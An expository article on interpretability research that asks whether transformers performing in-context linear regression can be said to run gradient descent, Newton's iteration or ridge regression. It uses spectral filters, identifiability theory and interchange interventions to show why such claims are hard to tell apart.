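# When several optimization algorithms fit the same network: the limits of identifying what a transformer computes

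## What it means to say which algorithm a network runs

A transformer is a type of neural network, best known as the basis of language models such as GPT-3. Given a few input–output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, a suitably trained transformer predicts the output for a new input about as accurately as textbook statistical methods. Since 2022, researchers have been trying to work out how. Some concluded that the network's layers carry out gradient descent, others found a closer match to Newton's method, and a few have built transformers that compute an exact formula instead.

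One set of measurements can fit several of these algorithms. Whether that is a contradiction depends on what it means for a network to run an algorithm.

Trivially, a network runs the arithmetic that its weights specify, and a complete trace of that arithmetic on a given input explains the output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation" and describes it as usually poor because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Researchers want a shorter procedure that a person could have written down in advance.

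### Transformers and in-context learning

A transformer processes a sequence of items called tokens. Each token starts as a vector of numbers, and the network passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each vector and adds it, so each position carries a running total through the stack. This running total is the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are that layer's activations.

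The update has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it computes a similarity score with the tokens before it, converts the scores into weights, and adds a weighted average of what those tokens carry. A small feed-forward network (an MLP) then transforms each position separately. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes one layer in simplified form as

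$$U^{\ell} = H^{\ell} + \text{Attention}(H^{\ell}), \qquad H^{\ell+1} = U^{\ell} + \text{MLP}(U^{\ell}),$$

where $H^{\ell}$ holds the activations at layer $\ell$.

Training adjusts a network's weights over a huge number of sequences and then stops. In-context learning happens after training, when the network uses examples in its input to make a prediction without changing its weights. If a language model is given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, it will usually supply the French. As Zhao stresses, only the activations differ from one prompt to the next, so any learning must happen in a single pass through the layers. This is why people talk about a learning algorithm inside the network, and why depth looks like computation time.

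### The regression problem and its solvers

Linear regression is a much better place to look for such an algorithm than natural language. Statisticians know the right answer to a regression problem and several ways to compute it, whereas nobody can write down the correct procedure for continuing a text.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical version of the problem. Each prompt has its own randomly drawn weight vector $w$, so the network cannot memorize $w$ during training. The prompt lists examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ with $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ and ends with a query $x$, for which the network should output $w \cdot x$. In two dimensions, for example, if the input (1, 0) has output 3 and the input (0, 1) has output −2, then $w$ is (3, −2) and the right answer for the query (2,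 1) is 4. The paper's experiments use 20 dimensions, up to 40 examples and a 12-layer network of the GPT-2 design.

A solver is a procedure that computes regression weights from examples. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the example inputs, $y$ the vector of outputs, and $S = X^\top X$ the data matrix.

- Least squares: $\hat w = S^{\dagger} X^\top y$. This gives the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which is the ordinary inverse where one exists and otherwise selects the shortest of the equally good weight vectors.
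- Ridge regression: $\hat w = (S + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$. This is least squares with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, which steadies the answer when the outputs are noisy or the inputs nearly redundant.
- Gradient descent: $w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,(S w_k - X^\top y)$. Starting from zero, it repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest, with $\eta$ setting the step size.
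- Preconditioned gradient descent: $w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta P\,(S w_k - X^\top y)$. A matrix $P$, the preconditioner, rescales the gradient before each step, so that directions in which plain gradient descent crawls can move faster.
- Iterative Newton: $M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$, with weights $w_k = M_k X^\top y$. It starts from a multiple of $S$ and repeatedly improves $M_k$ as an estimate of the inverse of $S$.

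Least squares and ridge regression specify an answer, while the other three specify a procedure for computing one. With suitable settings, all three procedures reach the least-squares answer, but at different speeds. Fu and colleagues give the standard results for getting within an error $\epsilon$. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa \log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. Iterative Newton needs on the order of $\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps.

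With a single input feature, the gap arises because each gradient step multiplies the missing fraction of the answer by a constant, while each Newton iteration squares it. If half the answer is missing at the start, three gradient steps might reduce the missing fraction to 1/4, 1/8 and then 1/16, while three Newton iterations would reduce it to 1/4, 1/16 and then 1/256. With many features, the same thing happens separately along each eigenvector of $S$, and a solver's spectral filter describes how much of the solution it has recovered along each one.

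Gradient descent was the natural first guess for what a transformer does with such a prompt. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) explains that this was because attention multiplies its inputs together, and gradient descent for linear regression needs only products. A closed formula also needs division, which a transformer can get from layer normalization, a standard component that rescales activations. The architecture therefore does not rule out the formula.

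### Reading a prediction out of every layer

A transformer normally makes one prediction, from its last layer. In the regression setting, this prediction is a linear function of that layer's activation vector $h$ at the query position, $\hat y = u \cdot h + v$. To get a prediction from an earlier layer, Fu and colleagues trained a new $u$ and $v$ on that layer's activations while keeping all other weights frozen, a method called layerwise readout. A 12-layer network yields 12 predictions per prompt, which improve from layer to layer.

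Researchers do much the same to language models with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output matrix to the activations of an intermediate layer to get a guess at the next word before the network has finished. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), this works badly on some models, including BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. The tuned lens fixes this by training a separate affine map for each layer to match the final layer's output. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) traces the idea to linear probes on image classifiers in 2016. It describes both lenses as treating the network as a process of "iterative inference", in which every layer refines a running guess.

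For regression this picture is very tempting. Plot the readout error against the layer number and the curve falls, just as a solver's error falls with the number of iterations. There is theory to go with it: as Fu and colleagues recount, von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that some choice of weights makes each attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. The arithmetic of the first step makes this plausible. Starting from $w_0 = 0$, the prediction after one step is

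$$x \cdot w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x),$$

a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the query. Attention computes sums of nearly this form. Hence the reading "one layer, one step".

The falling curve is informative, since Fu and colleagues found no such improvement across the layers of LSTMs, an older type of network that can learn the same task to some extent. But many procedures improve as they go, and a layer need not correspond to exactly one iteration. The readout is also trained separately to predict the true outputs, so it measures what a linear map can recover from a layer. A good prediction from layer 5 may therefore rely on numbers that layer 6 does not use. *PatchLens* (2026) makes the same point about the logit lens, which shows the information present in an activation but not what the model uses.

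### Four claims of rising strength

"The transformer runs gradient descent" can mean at least four things:

1. The network gives the same final answer as the algorithm.
2. The network's readout at every layer gives the same prediction as the algorithm after a matching number of steps.
3. The network's activations contain the algorithm's internal variables, such as the current weights $w_k$.
4. Changing one of those variables inside the network has the same effect on the output as changing it in the algorithm.

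Matching the final answer is weak evidence of which algorithm a network runs, because every solver that converges to least squares would match it. Sun and Toneva (2026) show the same problem in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* with a different task, checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They devised six procedures, of which four sort the list and inspect the result, and two count, relying on the fact that any missing number forces a duplicate. They hand-built a transformer for each procedure and made 100 variants of each. All 600 models scored above 96%, so accuracy is almost no help in telling whether a given model sorts or counts.

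Separate training runs may produce networks that solve the same problem with different algorithms. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes very small transformers that learned to produce the least-squares estimate in separate runs. In one run, the network did not seem to use layer normalization for the division that the closed formula requires. This evidence is tentative, and the paper also calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear".

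Agreement at every layer is harder to get by accident, but it still doesn't determine the internal variables. For example, two programs can run gradient descent while storing different things. The first stores the weights $w_k$, updates them, and multiplies them by the query at each step. The second never computes any weights. It stores the current error $r_i$ on each example and a running prediction for the query. At each step, it adds $\eta \sum_i r_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$ to the prediction and then corrects the errors in the same way. The two programs make identical predictions at every step, for every prompt, but a researcher would find $w_k$ only in the memory of the first.

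Even if a probe finds $w_k$ in the activations, the network may not use it, just as a program can compute a value and never refer to it again. Overwriting the value tests whether the network uses it. If later layers depend on $w_k$, the prediction should change by an amount that can be calculated from the algorithm beforehand.

Decades ago, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction, which Richardson, Varlet and colleagues summarize in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). He called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, or set of basic operations. Richardson and colleagues consider strong equivalence too demanding for comparing brains with computers. It is probably too demanding for comparing transformers with solvers as well,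 since softmax is not a basic operation of textbook gradient descent. The strictest of the four claims above requires the network and the solver to respond to interventions in the same way, but not to share basic operations.

### Identifiability

Statisticians studied this problem long before transformers existed. In *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) consider a researcher who observes some variables and wants to know the structure that generated them. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed variables. A structure is identifiable, within a given set of candidates, if no other candidate generates the same distribution. Collecting more data does not help distinguish observationally equivalent structures: "Anything not implied in this distribution is not a possible object of statistical inference."

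For algorithms, two lines are enough for an example:

- Program A: add 1, then double.
- Program B: double, then add 2.

Program A adds 1 to a number and then doubles the result, while program B doubles the number and then adds 2. Both turn any number $x$ into $2x + 2$, so recording only inputs and outputs can't distinguish them, however many trials are run. If the experiment also records the middle value, one trial with the input 3 is enough, because that value is 4 in program A and 6 in program B. Whether two programs are observationally equivalent therefore depends on what the experiment records.

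Whether we can tell which algorithm a network runs can also depend on the inputs. Koopmans and Reiersol consider two quantities related by a straight line, each observed with normally distributed measurement error. If the true quantities are also normally distributed, two means, two variances and a covariance describe everything observable, and any slope can reproduce these five numbers, given suitable errors. If the true quantities follow some other distribution, the data can determine the slope. Similarly, two solvers that give the same answers on one kind of regression problem may give different answers on another.

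The set of candidates matters just as much. A researcher who compares a transformer only with gradient descent and Newton's iteration will probably find that one fits better, because there are only two candidates. Koopmans and Reiersol warn that the choice of candidates should rest on prior knowledge and perhaps simplicity, not on the wish for a unique answer. Fu and colleagues found that their network tracks Newton's iteration closely but also tracks BFGS, another fast method, and they claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that corrects for the curvature of the error surface.

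Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, later turned identifiability into a calculable condition for models with finitely many parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the term to neural networks. They call an explanation identifiable when it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. They say two explanations conflict if they have the same goal and the same style of simplification but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

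### Intervening on a network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small network to decide whether (a equals b) equals (c equals d) for four objects a, b, c and d. The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. The network learned to do this without mistakes, but more than one algorithm always gives the right answer. The natural one computes two intermediate variables, "a equals b" and "c equals d", and compares them. A less natural one keeps only the identity of a as an intermediate variable and does all the comparing in the last step.

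Researchers can look for such an algorithm in two ways. They can start with a circuit, a part of the network's computational graph said to produce the behavior, and then work out what it computes. Here the circuit might be a few neurons that respond to matching pairs, plus their connections. Méloux and colleagues score a circuit by how often its answer, computed without the rest of the network, differs from the full network's. Researchers can instead start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for the algorithm's variables.

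The standard test for the second approach is the interchange intervention, which can distinguish the two algorithms even though they give the same answer on every ordinary input. Researchers run the network on a base input (A, B, C, D), where the answer is true because neither pair matches, and on a source input (E, E, F, G), where the first pair does match. They then rerun the base input, replacing the activations thought to hold "a equals b" with those from the source run. If the replaced activations do hold it, the network now compares a match with a mismatch, and the answer should flip to false. If they hold only the identity of a, the swap amounts to changing the input to (E, B, C, D), where neither pair matches, and the answer should stay true.

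Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. In the first layer of their network, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% for the algorithm with both equalities. They got about 50%, the level expected from guessing, for the algorithm that keeps only the identity of a. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on the network has the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory.

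The hard part is knowing where to swap. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes "p and q" from two inputs that are 0 for false and 1 for true. Its two hidden neurons hold the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is true if the hidden values sum to more than 1.8. The network is right on all four inputs. If we run it on the base input (false, true) but copy in the first hidden neuron's value from (true, true), the hidden values become 0.60 and 0.94. They sum to 1.54, so the output is still false, whereas it would have become true if that neuron held p.

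The network still keeps p and q separate, but in rotated form. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees makes the first number exactly p and the second exactly q. If we make the swap there and then undo the rotation, the sum is 1.88, so the output is true, as the algorithm requires. The rotation is an example of an alignment map, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) define in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* as an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations so that separate parts of the result can correspond to separate variables of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues use only rotations, which their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds by gradient descent.

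The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear, and a more flexible map makes it easier to find a match. Sun and Toneva treat a successful alignment as necessary for an interpretation, but not as a guarantee that the network implements the algorithm. Even programs A and B show the difficulty. Swapping their middle values between inputs never distinguishes them, because each program then outputs its answer for the other input. Setting the middle value to 4 does distinguish them, because A then outputs 8 and B outputs 6. But if the experimenter may first translate A's middle value $m$ into $2m - 2$ for use in B, the 4 becomes a 6 and B also outputs 8. With this translation, the outputs match for every other value too. Whether A and B are two algorithms or one therefore depends on whether the translation is allowed.

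## How different solvers arrive at the same predictions

Gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's iteration look like unrelated recipes for regression weights. Yet all of them predict the output for a query $x$ with a formula of the same form,

$$\hat y = x^\top q(S)\,X^\top y,$$

where $S = X^\top X$ is the data matrix and $q$ is an ordinary function of one number. Applying $q$ to a matrix means keeping its eigenvectors (the directions that $S$ stretches without turning) and replacing each eigenvalue $\lambda$ with $q(\lambda)$. Only $q$ changes from solver to solver. If two solvers have the same $q(\lambda)$ at every eigenvalue of $S$, they make the same prediction for every query, however they got there.

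### The share of the answer that a solver recovers

It is easiest to look at one eigenvector at a time. Let $v$ be an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue $\lambda$, which is large when the example inputs vary a lot along $v$. Let $c$ be the component of the least-squares solution $\hat w$ along $v$. Since $\hat w$ satisfies $S\hat w = X^\top y$, the vector $X^\top y$ has component $\lambda c$ along $v$, and the solver's weights have component $q(\lambda)\,\lambda\, c$. The factor

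$$f(\lambda) = \lambda\, q(\lambda)$$

is therefore the share of the least-squares coefficient that the solver has recovered in that direction. This function is the solver's spectral filter. For least squares itself, $f$ is 1 at every nonzero eigenvalue.

Ridge regression has $q(\lambda) = 1/(\lambda + \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the penalty strength (the letter $\lambda$ now stands for an eigenvalue). Its filter is

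$$f_{\text{ridge}}(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \mu}.$$

Ridge regression leaves directions with eigenvalues far above $\mu$ almost alone and shrinks those far below it almost to zero.

Gradient descent takes one more step of algebra. If $a_k$ is the component of the weights along $v$ after $k$ steps, the update rule becomes $a_{k+1} = a_k + \eta\lambda\,(c - a_k)$. Subtracting both sides from $c$ gives

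$$c - a_{k+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)(c - a_k),$$

so every step multiplies the missing part by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Starting from zero weights, the missing part is all of $c$, and after $k$ steps

$$f_{\text{GD}}(\lambda) = 1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k.$$

All of this also applies outside neural networks. Applied mathematicians call gradient descent on least squares Landweber iteration and ridge regression Tikhonov regularization. *Interpretable Operator Learning for Inverse Problems via Adaptive Spectral Filtering* (2026) writes the filter for each in terms of singular values. *Statistical inverse learning problems with random observations* (2023) describes spectral cut-off, a cruder method in the same family that keeps directions above a threshold and drops the rest.

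Some solvers don't fit this description. The conjugate gradient method's step sizes depend on the labels, so its $q$ changes when $y$ changes. Online gradient descent updates on one example at a time, so its predictions depend on the order of the examples, which $S$ does not encode.

The shared formula also means that some tests cannot tell these solvers apart. One such test is whether the weights implied by a transformer's predictions are a combination of the example inputs. Newton's iteration, gradient descent and ridge regression all pass it, because $X^\top y$ is a combination of the example inputs and multiplying it by any $q(S)$ from this family gives another one. Fu and colleagues found that their transformer's implied weights came close to being such a combination. They count this as further support for Newton's iteration, their proposed mechanism, but the result is also consistent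 with the other solvers.

### Newton's iteration is gradient descent with the steps counted differently

Newton's iteration keeps an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S$. Call its error $E_k = I - M_k S$. Substituting the update rule $M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$ gives

$$E_{k+1} = I - 2M_kS + M_kSM_kS = (I - M_kS)^2 = E_k^2.$$

Each iteration squares the error, so $E_k = E_0^{2^k}$, a standard result that appears in *Systematic Review of Newton-Schulz Iterations with Unified Factorizations* (2022). If the starting estimate is a multiple of the identity, $M_0 = \alpha I$, then $E_0 = I - \alpha S$ and the filter is

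$$f_{\text{Newton}}(\lambda) = 1 - (1 - \alpha\lambda)^{2^k}.$$

This is the gradient descent filter with $\eta = \alpha$ and $2^k$ steps, so $k$ Newton iterations give exactly the same weights as $2^k$ steps of gradient descent, for every set of examples and every query. Similarly, one can compute the 16th power of a number by multiplying by the number 15 times or by squaring four times.

The squaring can also be understood through the power series $\alpha(I + E_0 + E_0^2 + \dots)$ for the inverse of $S$. After $m$ steps, gradient descent has summed $m$ terms of this series. Each Newton iteration multiplies the current sum by $I + E_k$, which doubles the number of terms. *Convergence Rate Improvement of Richardson and Newton-Schulz Iterations* (2020) presents Newton's iteration as a fast way to expand a power series.

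The identity also explains why Newton's iteration needs only about $\log_2 m$ steps to reach the error that gradient descent reaches in $m$ steps.

Fu and colleagues start Newton's iteration from $M_0 = \alpha S$ instead, which makes $E_0 = I - \alpha S^2$. Gradient descent with $S$ as its preconditioner multiplies the missing part by $1 - \eta\lambda^2$ at each step, so the same identity holds: $k$ Newton iterations equal $2^k$ steps of this preconditioned descent when $\eta = \alpha$. (Anyone reproducing this from the paper should take $\alpha$ strictly below the printed value of $2/\|SS^\top\|_2$. At exactly that value, the initial error along the top eigenvector is −1, which squares to 1 and stays there. The first iterate is $M_1 = 2\alpha S - \alpha^2 S^3$, not the printed $2\alpha S - 4\alpha^2 S^3$.)

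Fu and colleagues see an "exponential separation" between the two methods, because the highest power of $S$ in $M_k$ is $2^{k+1} - 1$, whereas $k$ steps of plain gradient descent reach only a power of order $k$. This separation holds if one iteration counts as one unit of work. It is a good argument against the hypothesis that each layer takes one plain gradient step, because a 12-layer network would then have too few layers. But it can't settle whether a layer performs three Newton iterations or multiplies the number of descent steps by eight, since both change the predictions in the same way.

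"Preconditioned gradient descent" is an even looser label. If the preconditioner may depend on the examples, one step from zero with $P = (S + \mu I)^{-1}$ and $\eta = 1$ is ridge regression, and one step with $P = M_k$ is Newton's iteration. Any solver of the form $q(S)X^\top y$ is a single preconditioned step with $P = q(S)$. The label excludes some of these solvers only if the preconditioner is restricted, for instance to one fixed matrix for all prompts.

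### Early stopping as approximate ridge regression

Stopping gradient descent early does roughly what a ridge penalty does. The curves for ridge regression, $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$, and gradient descent, $1 - (1-\eta\lambda)^k$, both rise from 0 toward 1 as the eigenvalue $\lambda$ grows, and both methods recover the large-eigenvalue directions first. But the curves differ for any penalty above zero, so ridge regression, unlike Newton's iteration, is not gradient descent in another form.

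A small example gives a feel for how rough. Take two examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and let the true weights be (1, 1), so the labels are 1 and 0.5. The data matrix is diagonal with eigenvalues 1 and 0.25. With $\eta = \alpha = 1$ and Newton's iteration starting from $M_0 = I$, the filters give these shares:

| Solver | Share at eigenvalue 1 | Share at eigenvalue 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gradient step, or $M_0$ | 1 | 0.25 |
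| 2 gradient steps, or 1 Newton iteration | 1 | 0.4375 |
| 4 gradient steps, or 2 Newton iterations | 1 | 0.684 |
| Ridge, $\mu = 0.1157$ | 0.896 | 0.684 |
| Ridge, $\mu = 0.25$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The value $\mu = 0.1157$ makes ridge regression match four gradient steps in the weaker direction. It then falls about 10% short in the other one. A penalty that varied by direction could match both. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) gives the required penalty, which in the present notation is

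$$\mu(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{1 - (1-\eta\lambda)^k} - \lambda.$$

For four steps this comes to 0.1157 at eigenvalue 0.25 and zero at eigenvalue 1. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove the general result that, for a small enough step size, every iterate of gradient descent is the exact solution of a least-squares problem with a quadratic penalty. The penalty has the same eigenvectors as the data matrix, is larger in low-eigenvalue directions, and shrinks as the number of steps grows. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses early stopping, where the regularization is known, to test a method for estimating the implicit regularization in a training procedure.

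With an ordinary ridge penalty, which is the same in all directions, the two methods are usually paired by setting $\mu = 1/(\eta k)$. For four steps of size 1, this gives the last row of the table. Ali and colleagues study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the filter becomes $1 - e^{-t\lambda}$ at time $t$. They show that with $\mu = 1/t$, gradient flow recovers at least as much as ridge regression in every direction and at most 1.2985 times as much. Squaring 1.2985 gives their main bound, which is that the expected squared error of gradient flow's weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. If the true weights have no preferred direction on average and each method is tuned optimally, gradient flow's error is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression.

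In simulations the gap was smaller still. With 500 examples and 1,000 features, the lowest error of gradient flow was 1.0036 times that of ridge regression. When Ali and colleagues paired the methods by the length of their weight vectors, the ratio of their errors stayed below 1.0051 along the whole path. A researcher who compared a network with both methods by test error alone would have a hard time choosing between them.

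Other work has found large differences, however. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, prove that gradient descent is never more than a constant factor worse than ridge regression, while on some problems ridge regression is polynomially worse even with the best penalty. This is consistent with the result from Ali and colleagues that well-tuned ridge regression does at least as well as gradient flow, because that result averages over all directions of the true weights, whereas Wu and colleagues compare the methods on one problem at a time. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) also finds that early stopping matches optimally penalized ridge regression only in degenerate cases.

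The filters of ridge regression and gradient flow differ more at eigenvalues well above $\mu$ than at those well below it. At an eigenvalue ten times $\mu$, ridge regression misses 1/11 of the coefficient, or about 9%, while gradient flow at $t = 1/\mu$ misses $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%. If the true weights lie mostly along large-eigenvalue directions and there is little noise, ridge regression's error will be noticeable. At an eigenvalue a tenth of $\mu$, the two methods recover 9.1% and 9.5% of the coefficient respectively, a difference that few experiments could detect.

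### How cosine similarity hides a difference

Researchers often compare a network with a solver by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Fu and colleagues use it to compare prediction errors across positions in a prompt and to compare "induced weights", which they get by giving a network many queries with the same examples and fitting a linear rule to its answers. For each layer, they then pick the number of solver steps that maximizes the similarity, so each candidate solver gets its most favorable match.

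In the two-eigenvalue example, four gradient steps produce the weights (1, 0.684) and ridge regression with $\mu = 0.1157$ produces (0.896, 0.684). The angle between them is about 3 degrees, and the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.896 + 0.684^2}{\sqrt{1 + 0.684^2}\,\sqrt{0.896^2 + 0.684^2}} \approx 0.999.$$

Two solvers can have a cosine similarity of 0.999 and still make different predictions. For the query (1, 0), one predicts 1 and the other 0.896. The ridge solution with $\mu = 0.25$ scores slightly higher, at 0.9992 against 0.9987, even though its predictions are further off in both directions. This happens because cosine similarity ignores length, and shrinking both weights by nearly the same factor hardly changes the angle.

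Comparing errors is more sensitive because it removes the large part that any decent solver gets right. The weight errors are (0, −0.316) for gradient descent and (−0.104, −0.316) for ridge regression with $\mu = 0.1157$, and their cosine similarity is 0.95. Fu and colleagues argue that cosine similarity suits their setting because errors are usually small and the directions of induced weights are meaningful, and they report the same pattern with ordinary distance. That is somewhat reassuring, but a high cosine score still needs to be compared with the score that two known, different solvers get against each other on the same data.

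### Why training rewards the ridge answer

The agreement described so far comes from the solvers themselves. Training also pushes networks toward the same predictions, because the training loss depends on the predictions and not on how a network computes them.

Suppose that each prompt's true weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ in every direction, and that the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After seeing the examples, the probability density of a weight vector $w$ is proportional to

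$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y - Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

The most probable $w$ minimizes $\|y - Xw\|^2 + (\sigma^2/\tau^2)\|w\|^2$, which is the ridge objective with $\mu = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. A Gaussian peaks at its mean, so the ridge solution is also the posterior mean, the average of all weight vectors weighted by how probable they are given the examples.

The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the mean of the unknown output given the prompt. For these tasks, that mean is the ridge prediction, as Zhao explains in a chapter on in-context learning. Any architecture that trains well enough will therefore make predictions close to those of ridge regression on prompts like those it trained on. Without noise, $\mu$ is zero and the ridge solution becomes the least-squares solution with the smallest norm. If a trained transformer's last layer matches ridge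 regression or least squares, this mainly shows that training worked.

Nor are ridge regression and Newton's iteration rivals. Fu and colleagues also trained a transformer on labels with a noise level of 0.1, where the formula above gives $\mu = 0.01$ for true weights of variance 1. For comparison, they applied Newton's iteration to $S + \mu I$ in place of $S$. Starting from $\alpha I$, its filter would be

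$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \mu}\left[1 - \bigl(1 - \alpha(\lambda + \mu)\bigr)^{2^k}\right],$$

where the first factor is the ridge answer and the second is Newton's progress toward it. A network that matched this at every layer would be computing ridge regression by Newton's iteration, or by $2^k$ gradient steps on the penalized loss.

The training tasks can also be chosen to favor a solver other than ridge regression. For a fixed set of inputs, Ali and colleagues show that gradient flow stopped at time $t$ is the posterior mean under a different Gaussian prior, with more variance in some directions than in others. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty is also no longer optimal if the noise level changes from prompt to prompt. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) trained networks on prompts with a mixture of noise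 levels, a problem with no obvious closed-form solution.

### When the data cannot show the difference

A solver's predictions on a prompt depend on its filter only at the eigenvalues of that prompt's data matrix. If all the eigenvalues are equal, each filter reduces to a single number, and each solver outputs its number times the least-squares weights. The weights of any two solvers then have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 at any step after the start, provided both numbers are positive. Vladymyrov and colleagues use this simplification for inputs drawn independently with unit variance. With many examples, the data matrix is close to $n$ times the identity, where $n$ is the number of examples, so ridge regression scales the least-squares weights by $n/(n + \sigma^2)$ when the true weights have variance 1.

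Inputs with no preferred direction still produce unequal eigenvalues when there are few examples. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, gives an estimate of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. In 20 dimensions, the ratio is only about 1.5 with 2,000 examples, but about 34 with 40 examples, the most used in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. Their basic setup can therefore expose differences between filters, even though its inputs are drawn from a distribution with no preferred direction.

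Different solvers can also make the same prediction for some queries but not others. In the two-eigenvalue example, four gradient steps and ridge regression with $\mu = 0.1157$ both predict 0.684 for the query (0, 1). Their predictions differ only for queries with some component along the first axis. Averaging over random queries mixes the directions, which may be good for measuring overall performance but makes the filter harder to identify. It would be more informative to fix the examples, vary the query along each eigenvector, and plot the recovered share against the eigenvalue.

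Better data would distinguish ridge regression from gradient descent, but not Newton's iteration from the matching gradient descent, because those two agree at every eigenvalue.

### Two networks with the same prediction at every layer

Telling those two apart requires intervening on the computation. An invented example is a pair of three-layer networks that solve the two-eigenvalue problem with $\eta = \alpha = 1$.

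Network A runs gradient descent. It stores the current weights, reads the labels at every layer, and takes one step in each of the first two layers and two in the third. Network B runs Newton's iteration, and its three layers hold $M_0 = I$, $M_1$ and $M_2$. Each layer also multiplies its matrix by $X^\top y$ and the query, and stores the resulting prediction where a readout can access it.

After layers 1, 2 and 3, network A has taken a total of 1, 2 and 4 gradient steps, and network B has done the equivalent. In the direction with eigenvalue 0.25, both networks have recovered 0.25, 0.4375 and 0.684 of the coefficient after those layers. In the other direction, both have recovered all of it by the first layer. A layerwise readout gives identical results for the two networks on every prompt.

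Now flip the sign of every stored label after the second layer, and let the third layer run. This is an interchange intervention, with a source prompt that has the same inputs and opposite outputs. Along eigenvalue 0.25, where the true coefficient is 1:

- Network A enters the third layer with a weight of 0.4375, but its target is now −1. The missing part is −1.4375. Two gradient steps multiply it by $0.75^2 = 0.5625$, which leaves −0.809 missing, so the weight ends at $-1 + 0.809 = -0.191$.
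- Network B computes $M_2$ as before, because Newton's update uses only the inputs. It then multiplies by the flipped labels and ends at −0.684.

The gap arises because network A's weights already reflect the old labels and it has only two steps to undo their effect, while network B has nothing to undo. The experimenter still has to choose a query that shows the gap, because both networks end at −1 along the direction with eigenvalue 1.

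The result also depends on how network A stores its data. In the linear transformers that Vladymyrov and colleagues analyze, each layer updates the label slots, so a slot may later hold the remaining error on an example instead of its label. Suppose network A worked like that. After two steps, the remaining error along eigenvalue 0.25 is 0.5625. Flipping its sign and taking two more steps lowers the prediction from 0.4375 to +0.191. The algorithm is still gradient descent and makes the same predictions on every ordinary prompt, but the outcome of "flip the labels" has the opposite sign from when the slots still hold the labels. Predicting the result of an intervention therefore requires a hypothesis about what the slots contain as well as about the algorithm.

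What the layers store also affects what a linear readout can recover when a transformer runs Newton's iteration. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers. Their construction uses three layers to set up $M_0$, one for each iteration, and five to turn the result into a prediction. It does not use the labels until the last iteration is done. Until then, the activations at the query position contain nothing about the labels, so a linear readout there could not predict the output until the final few layers. The construction therefore would not produce the steady layer-by-layer improvement that the same paper measures in trained networks.

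A third network, C, could run gradient descent on the query instead of the weights, without using the labels in its updates. It would look for a vector $z$ with $Sz = x$ by starting from zero and repeating $z \leftarrow z + \eta\,(x - Sz)$, then predict $z^\top X^\top y$. With 1, 1 and 2 steps in its three layers, network C makes the same predictions as the other two at every layer. After the label flip it ends at −0.684, like network B. The flip therefore detects whether a network's stored state depends on the labels, which is not quite the same as detecting gradient descent.

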